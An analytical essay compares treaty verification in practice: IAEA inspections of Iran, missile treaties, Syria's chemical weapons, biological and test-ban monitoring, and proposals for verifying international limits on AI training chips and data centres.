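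The Board put off the report to the Security Council. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said they hoped Iran would take "this final opportunity" to cooperate. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in about a week later.

### Iran after the strikes

Until the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the strikes. At 60 per cent, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's planning figure if Iran enriched it further.

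In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, including at the bombed sites. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the Security Council restrictions that the 2015 agreement had lifted. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board demanded full information about its uranium.

The IAEA wrote to Iran on 29 January 2026 that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the November report, includes this warning. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped almost all its remaining inspections. It has since inspected only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

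On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report on Iran in 20 years. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the Council. Kerr dates the Board's finding of non-compliance to 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, and notes that the June 2026 resolution contained no new finding. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* likewise separates the finding, which concerned old uranium traces, from the later dispute about access. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), however, says that the Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2026 for denying access after the strikes.

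Iran has made the opposite mistake. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the country's foreign ministry spokesman blamed the American and Israeli attacks for what others called non-compliance. The attacks may help explain why inspectors cannot reach the bombed plants, but they cannot explain the Board's earlier finding, which concerned questions that Iran had failed to answer since 2019.

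The November report also raised a concern about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. They still have not seen it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The report describes a failure to verify declared material, so the check was incomplete even by the standard of Joyner, who would confine the IAEA to verifying such material. At the Board's meeting later in November, the United States, France, Germany and Britain said little if any progress had been made. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Iran, Russia and China had delivered a joint statement the day before. They said inspections could fully resume only after the hostilities and threats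 ended and Iran received credible guarantees against another attack.

If inspectors return, they may be unable to re-establish everything they knew in June 2025. Suppose they measure 380 kg of the most highly enriched uranium. The missing 60.9 kg would contain about 37 kg of uranium-235, more than enough for one bomb by the IAEA's planning figure. It might be under rubble, scattered by an explosion or hidden elsewhere. Inspectors could search the ruins and take samples, but they would have no unbroken record showing how much the bombs had destroyed.

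### Iran's case for withholding access

Iran says it still accepts its safeguards obligations but cannot carry them out under present conditions. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It argues that its agreement contains no rules for inspection during a war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran has also promised to resume full safeguards as soon as legal and actual conditions permit.

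Iran's mission in Vienna gives a more specific reason in its explanatory note on the November report. The United States sits on the IAEA's Board, so Iran expects it to learn what inspectors report, and sees no firm guarantee that the Americans would not use the information to choose targets. The note also cites an American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Separately, Iran denies that the Security Council's old resolutions are back in force, arguing that the 2015 resolution that ended them expired in October 2025.

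The fear about targets is the strongest part of this case. A report that gives the location of 440.9 kg of enriched uranium would help a government planning to bomb it. Grossi has promised to try to protect confidential information, but he cannot promise that no member state will obtain it. The danger to inspectors is also real, since the agency itself withdrew them in June 2025.

The legal argument is weaker. The model agreement has a procedure for when a state has good reason to limit access, such as a major safety problem. Carlson explains that the state and the IAEA must then promptly make other arrangements that let the agency do its work. He wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet used the procedure, and it was probably not written with air raids in mind. But it suggests that an emergency can change how inspectors work without ending the state's duty to let them work. The Cairo agreement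 was an arrangement of this kind, and Iran ended it over a dispute about sanctions.

General international law can also excuse a state while events beyond its control make a duty materially impossible to perform. This might excuse Iran from allowing inspection of a collapsed tunnel that nobody can enter safely. It is harder to apply to a written report on uranium, which Iran could send without letting anyone into a damaged site. The threat of another attack makes sending the report dangerous but not impossible. Iran has also let inspectors into Bushehr during the same period, so some inspection can continue.

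Grossi maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. This is the safer rule for the system, because a government that wants a bomb often has powerful enemies and could usually claim to be under threat. But the rule is demanding for a state whose enemies have bombed its declared plants. The IAEA seems to recognise this. In November it urged Iran to consider gradual steps towards the return of inspectors. These could begin with places that hold no sensitive material or with sealed information about the stock.

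### What a refusal shows

A state's refusal to admit inspectors can be a breach without being good evidence that it is hiding a weapons programme. Its value as evidence depends on how often an honest state would refuse in the same position. Suppose that in peacetime 60 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of honest states would turn inspectors away. A government that had put the chance of cheating at 10 per cent should raise its estimate to 40 per cent after a refusal.

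Now suppose that the state has been bombed and expects more attacks. Perhaps 90 per cent of violators would refuse inspections, but so would 60 per cent of honest states. The same refusal then raises the chance that the state is a violator from 10 per cent to only about 14 per cent. These figures are invented, and many governments would start with a much higher suspicion of Iran, whose uranium, enriched to 60 per cent, was already close to weapons grade. But the figures still show that an attack can leave other governments with less information, both by stopping inspections and by making a refusal harder to interpret.

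Iraq's poor answers in 2003 were weak evidence of concealment, because a government that had kept no records in 1991 could not answer well even if it was telling the truth. Iran's silence about the uranium traces before June 2025 is stronger evidence of concealment than its silence about its uranium stock since then, because bomb damage could not explain the earlier silence.

### The cost of the wrong default

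When inspectors cannot tell, governments need a default, and each has a cost. If they treat the state as compliant, they may give a violator time to finish a bomb. If they treat it as a violator, they may punish an honest state or go to war over weapons that do not exist. The two errors determine how much suspicion should be enough for a particular action:

threshold = harm of acting against an honest state / (that harm + harm of failing to act against a violator)

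Carlson's standard, the balance of probabilities, makes sense when acting against an honest state would be about as bad as leaving a violator alone, because the threshold for acting is then 50 per cent. A visit to a suspicious building does little harm to an honest state, so if missing a violator would be 19 times worse, a 5 per cent chance of a violation is enough to justify the visit. Invading an honest state does enormous harm. If that harm would be four times as great as the harm of leaving a violator alone, governments should be at least 80 per cent sure before they invade.

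No single presumption about compliance can therefore serve for every decision. The gaps in Iraq's accounts justified more inspections in 2003, and Resolution 1441 provided for them. The American and British governments used those gaps to argue for an invasion, for which they needed far better evidence. Presuming compliance would have avoided that mistake, but in 1990 it would have protected a real Iraqi weapons programme.

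The same reasoning supports a demand that Iran account for its uranium. Answering would do an honest Iran relatively little harm if the IAEA could keep the answer from military planners, and an unexamined stock large enough for ten bombs could be very dangerous. The threat of attack makes answering riskier for Iran, so governments that want the information have good reason to reduce that threat. If they would treat Iran as a violator whatever it disclosed, it would have little reason to tell them where the uranium is.

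Leaving the question open is also a choice, and it does more harm the longer it lasts. In June 2025 inspectors could have compared the stock with records only days or weeks old. By November 2026 those records were about 17 months old, and Iran had had all that time to move the uranium without inspectors seeing it. Such a gap would make it harder for Iran to prove its case if it were honest, and would make missing material easier to explain if it were not.

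## What chemical, biological, test-ban and missile treaties show

Unlike a missile in a silo, Iran's enriched uranium is easy to move and has civilian as well as military uses. If the value of an inspection depends on what inspectors examine, inspections under treaties on other weapons should give different results.

| Treaty | What inspectors check | Access | Strongest statement they can support |
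|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaties of 1987 and 2010 | Missiles, launchers and, from 2010, deployed warheads | A limited number of visits to listed sites | These missiles are destroyed, or this one carries the declared number of warheads |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared weapons and chemical plants | Routine visits, and challenge inspections that no state has requested | The state has destroyed everything it declared |
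| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | None | None |
| Comprehensive test ban | Shock waves, sound and radioactive traces | Sensors around the world, but no visits until the treaty is in force | The sensors recorded no sign of an explosion above about 500 tonnes |

### Missiles and warheads

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side listed its missiles and their locations, and inspectors from the other side checked the list. They then watched crews burn, crush, blow up or launch the missiles. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

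Inspectors also had to make sure that nobody built replacements. The Soviet Union was still allowed to produce the SS-25, a longer-range missile that closely resembled the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore watched the gate of the factory in Votkinsk and could X-ray missile canisters leaving it.

The inspections covered only listed sites, and the lists had gaps. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had missiles of a banned Soviet type that were not on the Soviet list. Moscow replied that it had transferred them before the treaty. Under the treaty, the right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new banned cruise missile, which American officials later said Russia had probably begun to develop by the mid-2000s. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher and gave the missile's range as 480 km, just under the limit,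 but visitors could not check the range by looking at a canister. The United States left the treaty that August. Inspection had established that the old missiles were gone but could not establish that Russia had developed no new ones.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty allowed on-site inspections. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the host of an inspection at a missile or submarine base first had to declare the number of warheads on every deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year.

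The host had to declare its warhead figures before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. If Russia had put undeclared warheads on one missile in ten at every base, one inspection would have had a 10 per cent chance of exposing this, and ten inspections would have had about a 65 per cent chance.

Both countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection (Korda, 2023, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*). In February 2023 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

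American assessments of Russia's compliance with New START became less confident as the last inspections and declarations grew older. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* reports that Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022 and 1,549 that September, one below the limit. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the State Department thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant. In its next report, quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, the Department warned that its confidence "will diminish over time" without verification. By the end of 2024 it still had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead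 limit during parts of the year.

The Department said for each of these years that it could not certify Russia's compliance. It found that Russia had plainly broken its duty to admit inspectors and send data, but it could not verify Russia's warhead total. The Department did not think the violations threatened American national security, a judgment consistent with the view that verification only has to catch militarily significant cheating. It also acknowledged that inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of warheads. Inspections would still have reduced that uncertainty, and the risk of exposure might have discouraged false declarations.

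New START expired on 5 February 2026. The next day DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that inspections and data exchanges had contributed to "some level of verification" (*Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*). His main complaint was that the treaty did not cover Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons or any of China's arsenal. This is a fair warning about relying on things that are easy to count, because a state could comply fully with New START while building up weapons outside it.

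### Syria's chemical declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under verification by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles worldwide by 2023. The destruction of a tank of nerve agent is easy to verify because inspectors can measure the tank's contents, take a sample and watch the agent go into the incinerator.

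Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed in 2014 and destroyed. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. Al-Bab (2025), a blog about the Arab world, recalls that people on social media then claimed Syria had no chemical weapons left, but the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria declared.

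OPCW inspectors soon doubted Syria's declaration. In 2016 the head of the OPCW complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". *UN Hails New Era Of Cooperation Over Syria’s Chemical Weapons Stockpile* (Mishra, 2025) notes that Syria amended the declaration 20 times under President Bashar al-Assad without satisfying the inspectors. In June 2024, 17 of 24 issues remained open, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Renewed Cooperation on Chemical Weapons File Bearing Positive Results*. These included undeclared research and large quantities of agents and munitions whose fate the OPCW could not verify.

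Syria attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, which was strong evidence that it had kept some of its stock or made more. The chlorine attack on Douma in 2018 was harder to connect with Syria's declaration, because water companies and factories use chlorine every day. The convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity suited to that purpose. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council therefore asked Syria to declare chlorine only if it was held for forbidden purposes. Inspectors who find a cylinder of chlorine have to establish what it is for before they can call it a violation, which they usually do not need to do with sarin.

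The OPCW could search much more widely after Assad fell in December 2024. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 places, interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents. They had also sampled buried barrels and found chemical warfare agent in them. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) estimated that more than 100 undeclared places might have been involved in the programme. The new government cooperated, but 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and fighting in the region forced the team to leave the country for several weeks.

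That May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June, Syria corrected its declaration, adding another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical for making nerve agents, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026). In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such work in Syria since 2014. In November, inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to SANA, Syria's state news agency.

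For 12 years the OPCW refused to call Syria's declaration accurate and complete, and the finds show that it was right. They are also strong evidence against the Russian delegate's claim to the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself". Inspectors reached their judgement long before they found the hidden bombs, mainly by comparing Syria's statements with samples, documents and interviews. As in North Korea, they could show that a declaration was false without knowing what was missing.

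Syria's corrected declaration may never be shown to be complete. Mohamad Katoub, the new government's ambassador to the OPCW, said in an interview that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration". *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that he blamed this partly on Israeli air strikes that hit weapons sites after Assad's fall. Syria's foreign minister said in October that the old government had hidden or destroyed records, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW can watch crews destroy every bomb it finds, but it has no reliable total to check whether any remain.

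### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The convention does allow inspections beyond declared sites. Any member may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It must then give the inspectors some access to the site within 108 hours, though it may cover equipment or restrict entry to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

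The challenge inspection is a stronger power than the IAEA's special inspection, but no member has used it. The United States has accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for one.

An accuser has several reasons not to request an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused state might retaliate with a request of its own. Inspectors might also find nothing even if the accusation were true, because the state could have five days to remove a small stock between the first notice and the deadline for access. Other governments would probably still treat that result as an acquittal. A government that is fairly sure of its intelligence may therefore prefer to keep making the accusation without testing it.

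Syria seemed an obvious case for a first challenge inspection request. After the Douma attack in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. In November 2017, under a special decision of its Council, the OPCW had inspected one of the targets, a research centre at Barzah in Damascus, and had seen no activity that broke the convention.

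The three governments evidently did not think the clean result was conclusive. They may have had intelligence that the inspectors lacked. But the episode weakens the case for a challenge inspection, since inspectors could already enter Barzah and their report had not changed the governments' minds. A request for one would have been more useful at a site the OPCW had never visited.

The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent for requesting inspections. This is sensible, because a request would seem less like an accusation if members had already used the procedure on minor questions. The longer they leave it unused, the more hostile a request will look. A state that is thinking of hiding a plant also has little reason to fear an inspection that nobody has requested in nearly 30 years.

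### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. It bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, in any quantity, and weapons to deliver them. Measuring stocks would be of little use to an inspector, because a state could destroy all but one vial of bacteria and grow the stock again. It could do this in the same kind of fermenters that companies use to make vaccines.

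The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. It hid much of its weapons programme in a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. After a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, the Soviet government agreed to exchange visits. In January 1991 British and American experts went to four Biopreparat sites. They saw a chamber for explosive tests and far more production capacity than the declared research needed, which made them more suspicious.

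A Soviet team visited American sites that December. One of its leaders, Ken Alibek, wrote after defecting that the trip had convinced him the United States had no offensive programme. The official Soviet report nevertheless claimed to have found signs of one. The visits gave each government support for its accusation, even though the two sides had seen very different things.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992, and that September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. British and American teams saw more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in Britain and the United States, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The exchanges then stalled over access to military laboratories. Western inspectors have never seen Russia's main military biological sites, and the United States still says Russia has an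 offensive programme.

These visits confirmed some of what defectors had said and made it harder for Moscow to deny the programme. But they did not ease suspicion, because neither side could rule out a military purpose from the equipment it was shown, and the most suspicious places stayed closed.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to expose or deter cheating, and that inspectors might learn companies' trade secrets or details of American defences against biological attack. Supporters answered that some information was better than none, and that chemical companies already accepted inspectors.

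Mahley was right that the evidence would be weak. A laboratory that studies defences against anthrax needs to grow anthrax, so inspectors would find something worrying at many honest sites. Suppose, with invented figures, that a visit raised an alarm at 30 per cent of states with a weapons programme and at 25 per cent of states without one. An alarm would then increase the estimated probability that a state had a programme from 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent. This argument applies mainly to routine visits, and is a poor reason to reject investigations of an unusual outbreak or an alleged attack, because inspectors could then look for one particular organism.

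Talks resumed slowly, and in December 2022 members set up a working group to consider measures that included verification. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and at the latest before their next review conference, due by 2027. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system. Software might help analysts compare purchases, publications and disease reports, but those analysts would face the same difficulty as the visitors of the 1990s if the data fitted both a vaccine plant and a weapons plant. In 2026 the convention still has no inspectorate and no agreed method of verification.

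### An alleged nuclear test in 2020

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. It is not in force because it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires, including those of the United States and China. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network already works, with 307 certified facilities recording vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles or gases.

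The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, says it can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Smaller tests produce faint signals that reach few stations, so analysts have trouble distinguishing them from small earthquakes and mine blasts.

A state can also weaken the signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The air in the cavity absorbs much of the shock before it reaches the rock. The United States and the Soviet Union were already arguing about decoupling in 1963. In an American experiment in 1966, a cavity in salt weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.

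In his speech of 6 February 2026, DiNanno accused China of using this technique to hide a test on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, China's test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, as WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports.

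A common rule for explosions in hard rock relates magnitude to yield:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes)

The rule gives about 5 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75. If a cavity weakened the signal by the full factor of 70, the explosion could have been nearly 400 tonnes. These figures are rough because the rule comes from much larger explosions, but they show that the American account is physically possible. A small earthquake can have the same magnitude, so the account remains unproven.

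The network's head, Robert Floyd, made two statements that can seem to conflict. On 6 February he said that the network "did not detect any event consistent with" a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February he said that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. He added that both were far below 500 tonnes and that the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

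The statements are compatible, because sensors can register a tremor without giving analysts enough information to say what caused it. In an interview on 11 February, after the first statement but before the second, Ambassador Li Song cited Floyd's words from the first as a refutation of the accusation (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That claims too much. The network would probably not have recognised a test of a few hundred tonnes hidden in a cavity, so its failure to recognise one is little evidence that none took place.

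The American case has a gap too. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, but the network recorded two events, and the positions Floyd gave for them are almost 60 km apart. This makes "very little possibility" sound too confident, but it does not refute Yeaw, because estimates of where such faint events took place can be badly wrong. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence either way in satellite images. The United States may have other intelligence that it has not published.

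If the treaty were in force, members could request an on-site inspection, and 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve it. Inspectors could look for a cavity, drill for debris and sample gases from the soil. They would need to arrive quickly, because one of the most useful gases, argon-37, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. Hardly any of it would remain from a test in 2020, so inspectors arriving six years later would miss some of the best evidence. A delay of that length would not prevent inspectors from counting missiles.

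### What lets an inspection settle a question

Inspection was most conclusive when inspectors could count objects. Inspectors who distrust each other's governments will still agree on whether a missile carries three warheads or four, but they might disagree for years about whether a fermenter is too large for a vaccine plant. Treaty drafters can make counting easier. New START, for example, gave each missile its own identifying number so that a host could not have the same missile counted twice at different bases.

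For inspection to establish compliance, the object inspected must also have no innocent use. When inspectors in Syria found rockets of the type used in the sarin attack on Ghouta, the rockets' purpose was clear. Chlorine and fermenters have both civilian and weapons uses, so counting them more carefully does not show what they are for. People who judge compliance by purpose therefore have a much stronger case about biology than about missiles.

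Finally, inspectors need a complete baseline, a list of everything that existed at the start, so that they can treat any item not on it as a violation. Each side in the missile treaties could check much of the other's list against years of its own satellite images. Nobody had an equivalent record of Syria's chemical stocks, so verifying the destruction of 1,300 tonnes did not establish whether Syria had more. The East German missiles show that even a good baseline can be incomplete.

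Inspectors can account for declared uranium much more firmly than they can rule out hidden uranium or a plan to make a bomb. Declared uranium is easy to count, but inspectors rarely know for certain how much a state had to begin with, and uranium also has peaceful uses.

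## What monitoring of chips and data centres could establish

AI chips are hard to monitor for much the same reasons as uranium. Inspectors can count the chips in front of them, but nobody has a complete list of those that exist, and nearly all their uses are lawful. International agreements to inspect data centres are still only proposals, so there is no record from which to judge how well inspections would work.

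To train a large AI model, a developer uses computer chips to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. This requires an enormous number of arithmetic operations. For a leading model, it takes thousands of specialised chips and usually several months. Governments might prefer to regulate what a model can do, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn this only after training. A developer can estimate the number of operations beforehand, so regulators can use it as a rough substitute.

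Besides chips, training needs electricity, data and algorithms, which an agreement could also try to track. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, prefer to track chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space. A finished model fits on ordinary storage devices, but a data centre with 10,000 leading chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment.

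### The main proposals

The strictest of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers fear that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely.

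The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval after checking the code. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The ban would affect leading companies immediately, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model.

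Baker and colleagues ask how one government could check another's claims about work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification but do not propose a particular limit.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Keep records of what each chip runs | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
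| Taps on the network between chips | Compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | Needs development |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations in confidence | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies in what people say | Could start soon |
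| National intelligence | Search for violations with or without cooperation | Already exists |

They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so several together would provide backup. But layers that fail together provide less backup, so six may be worth much less against a hidden site than against a declared one. To use invented figures, if all six had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. A secret data centre, however, might use older chips without the new security features, and nobody would have installed taps or sensors there. The three remaining layers would have a combined chance of about 88 per cent. If the staff were few and loyal, each of the three might have only a 10 per cent chance, or about 27 per cent together.

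*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how to locate chips, how to show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and how to confirm that tests of a model are genuine. The last problem also arises in audits of companies. The paper concludes that access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras immediately if governments let them in, while most of the other mechanisms would take years of research.

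One of the more promising monitoring tools is a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, record what the chip does and resist tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version within two years and then add it to existing chips. For security features built into the chips themselves, Scher and colleagues used another group's estimate of two to five years. A year after that estimate came out, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and did not shorten it. Their draft therefore relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access.

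### Whether the declared chips are there

The statement "this data centre is monitored" can mean that all the declared chips are there, that no significant number of chips is elsewhere, or that the chips are used only for permitted work. In safeguards terms, these are claims about correctness, completeness and purpose. A government could have good evidence for one and almost none for the others.

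The correctness of a country's declaration is the easiest thing to establish. Under the draft agreement, each country would have 120 days to bring its larger clusters into declared facilities and register the chips by type, location and, where possible, serial number. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the agreement's technical body had certified their destruction, so an owner could not take chips off the register just by calling them scrap. Inspectors could check the register much as they checked lists of missiles.

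*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as an established but invasive way to confirm where chips are. A less invasive method, which the paper calls novel, is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the server. Scher and Thiergart add that this works only if the chip can protect the secret key that identifies it, which probably requires better security than chips have now.

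The main obstacle to counting chips is that no international body has the power to require a list of the hardware in data centres. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. One was the itemised list of nuclear material that a plant sends to the agency. Krawec considers a similar list for data centre hardware sound in principle but rates its feasibility as low because no body can require it.

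### Whether there are chips elsewhere

Finding no violations at declared data centres provides almost no evidence about hidden ones, just as inspecting declared nuclear plants provides almost none about secret plants. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become unworkable if dangerous systems came to need less computing power.

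Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had identified the data centres of only about 15 per cent. It had concentrated on large sites, so a wider search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those may belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked, but a million chips is still far more than a limit of 16.

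Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with about 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. In one trial, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Four is a small number, but the result is consistent with the differences in cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out with full confidence if the owner deliberately hides the site.

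Supply records are more useful than searches for buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Belfield compares this with the nuclear industry, where between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive items that supplier governments control. Inspectors at a few factories could follow new chips from production to installation. China's own supply chain complicates this, but Scher and colleagues still consider monitoring production quite feasible.

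Production records cannot account for chips sold before monitoring began. Scher and colleagues would look for those chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with data centre technicians, whistleblowers and intelligence. They acknowledge that finding every cluster of more than 16 chips would be difficult. Domestic police could do much of the work if their government wanted to find the chips, but other countries would worry that it might be hiding them.

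The draft provides challenge inspections for that situation. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, much sooner than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the agreement's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, and a veto is most likely to matter when one power thinks the other is cheating. Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the chemical convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council votes to stop it. They expect both powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence, which would partly make up for a blocked inspection.

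### Whether the chips do permitted work

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one (inference), and an inspector cannot tell which they are doing by looking at them. One answer is to have the operator account for the chips' time, much as a nuclear plant accounts for its nuclear material. The operator declares every job, inspectors rerun a sample to confirm the declared results, and both sides check whether enough unexplained time remains for a violation.

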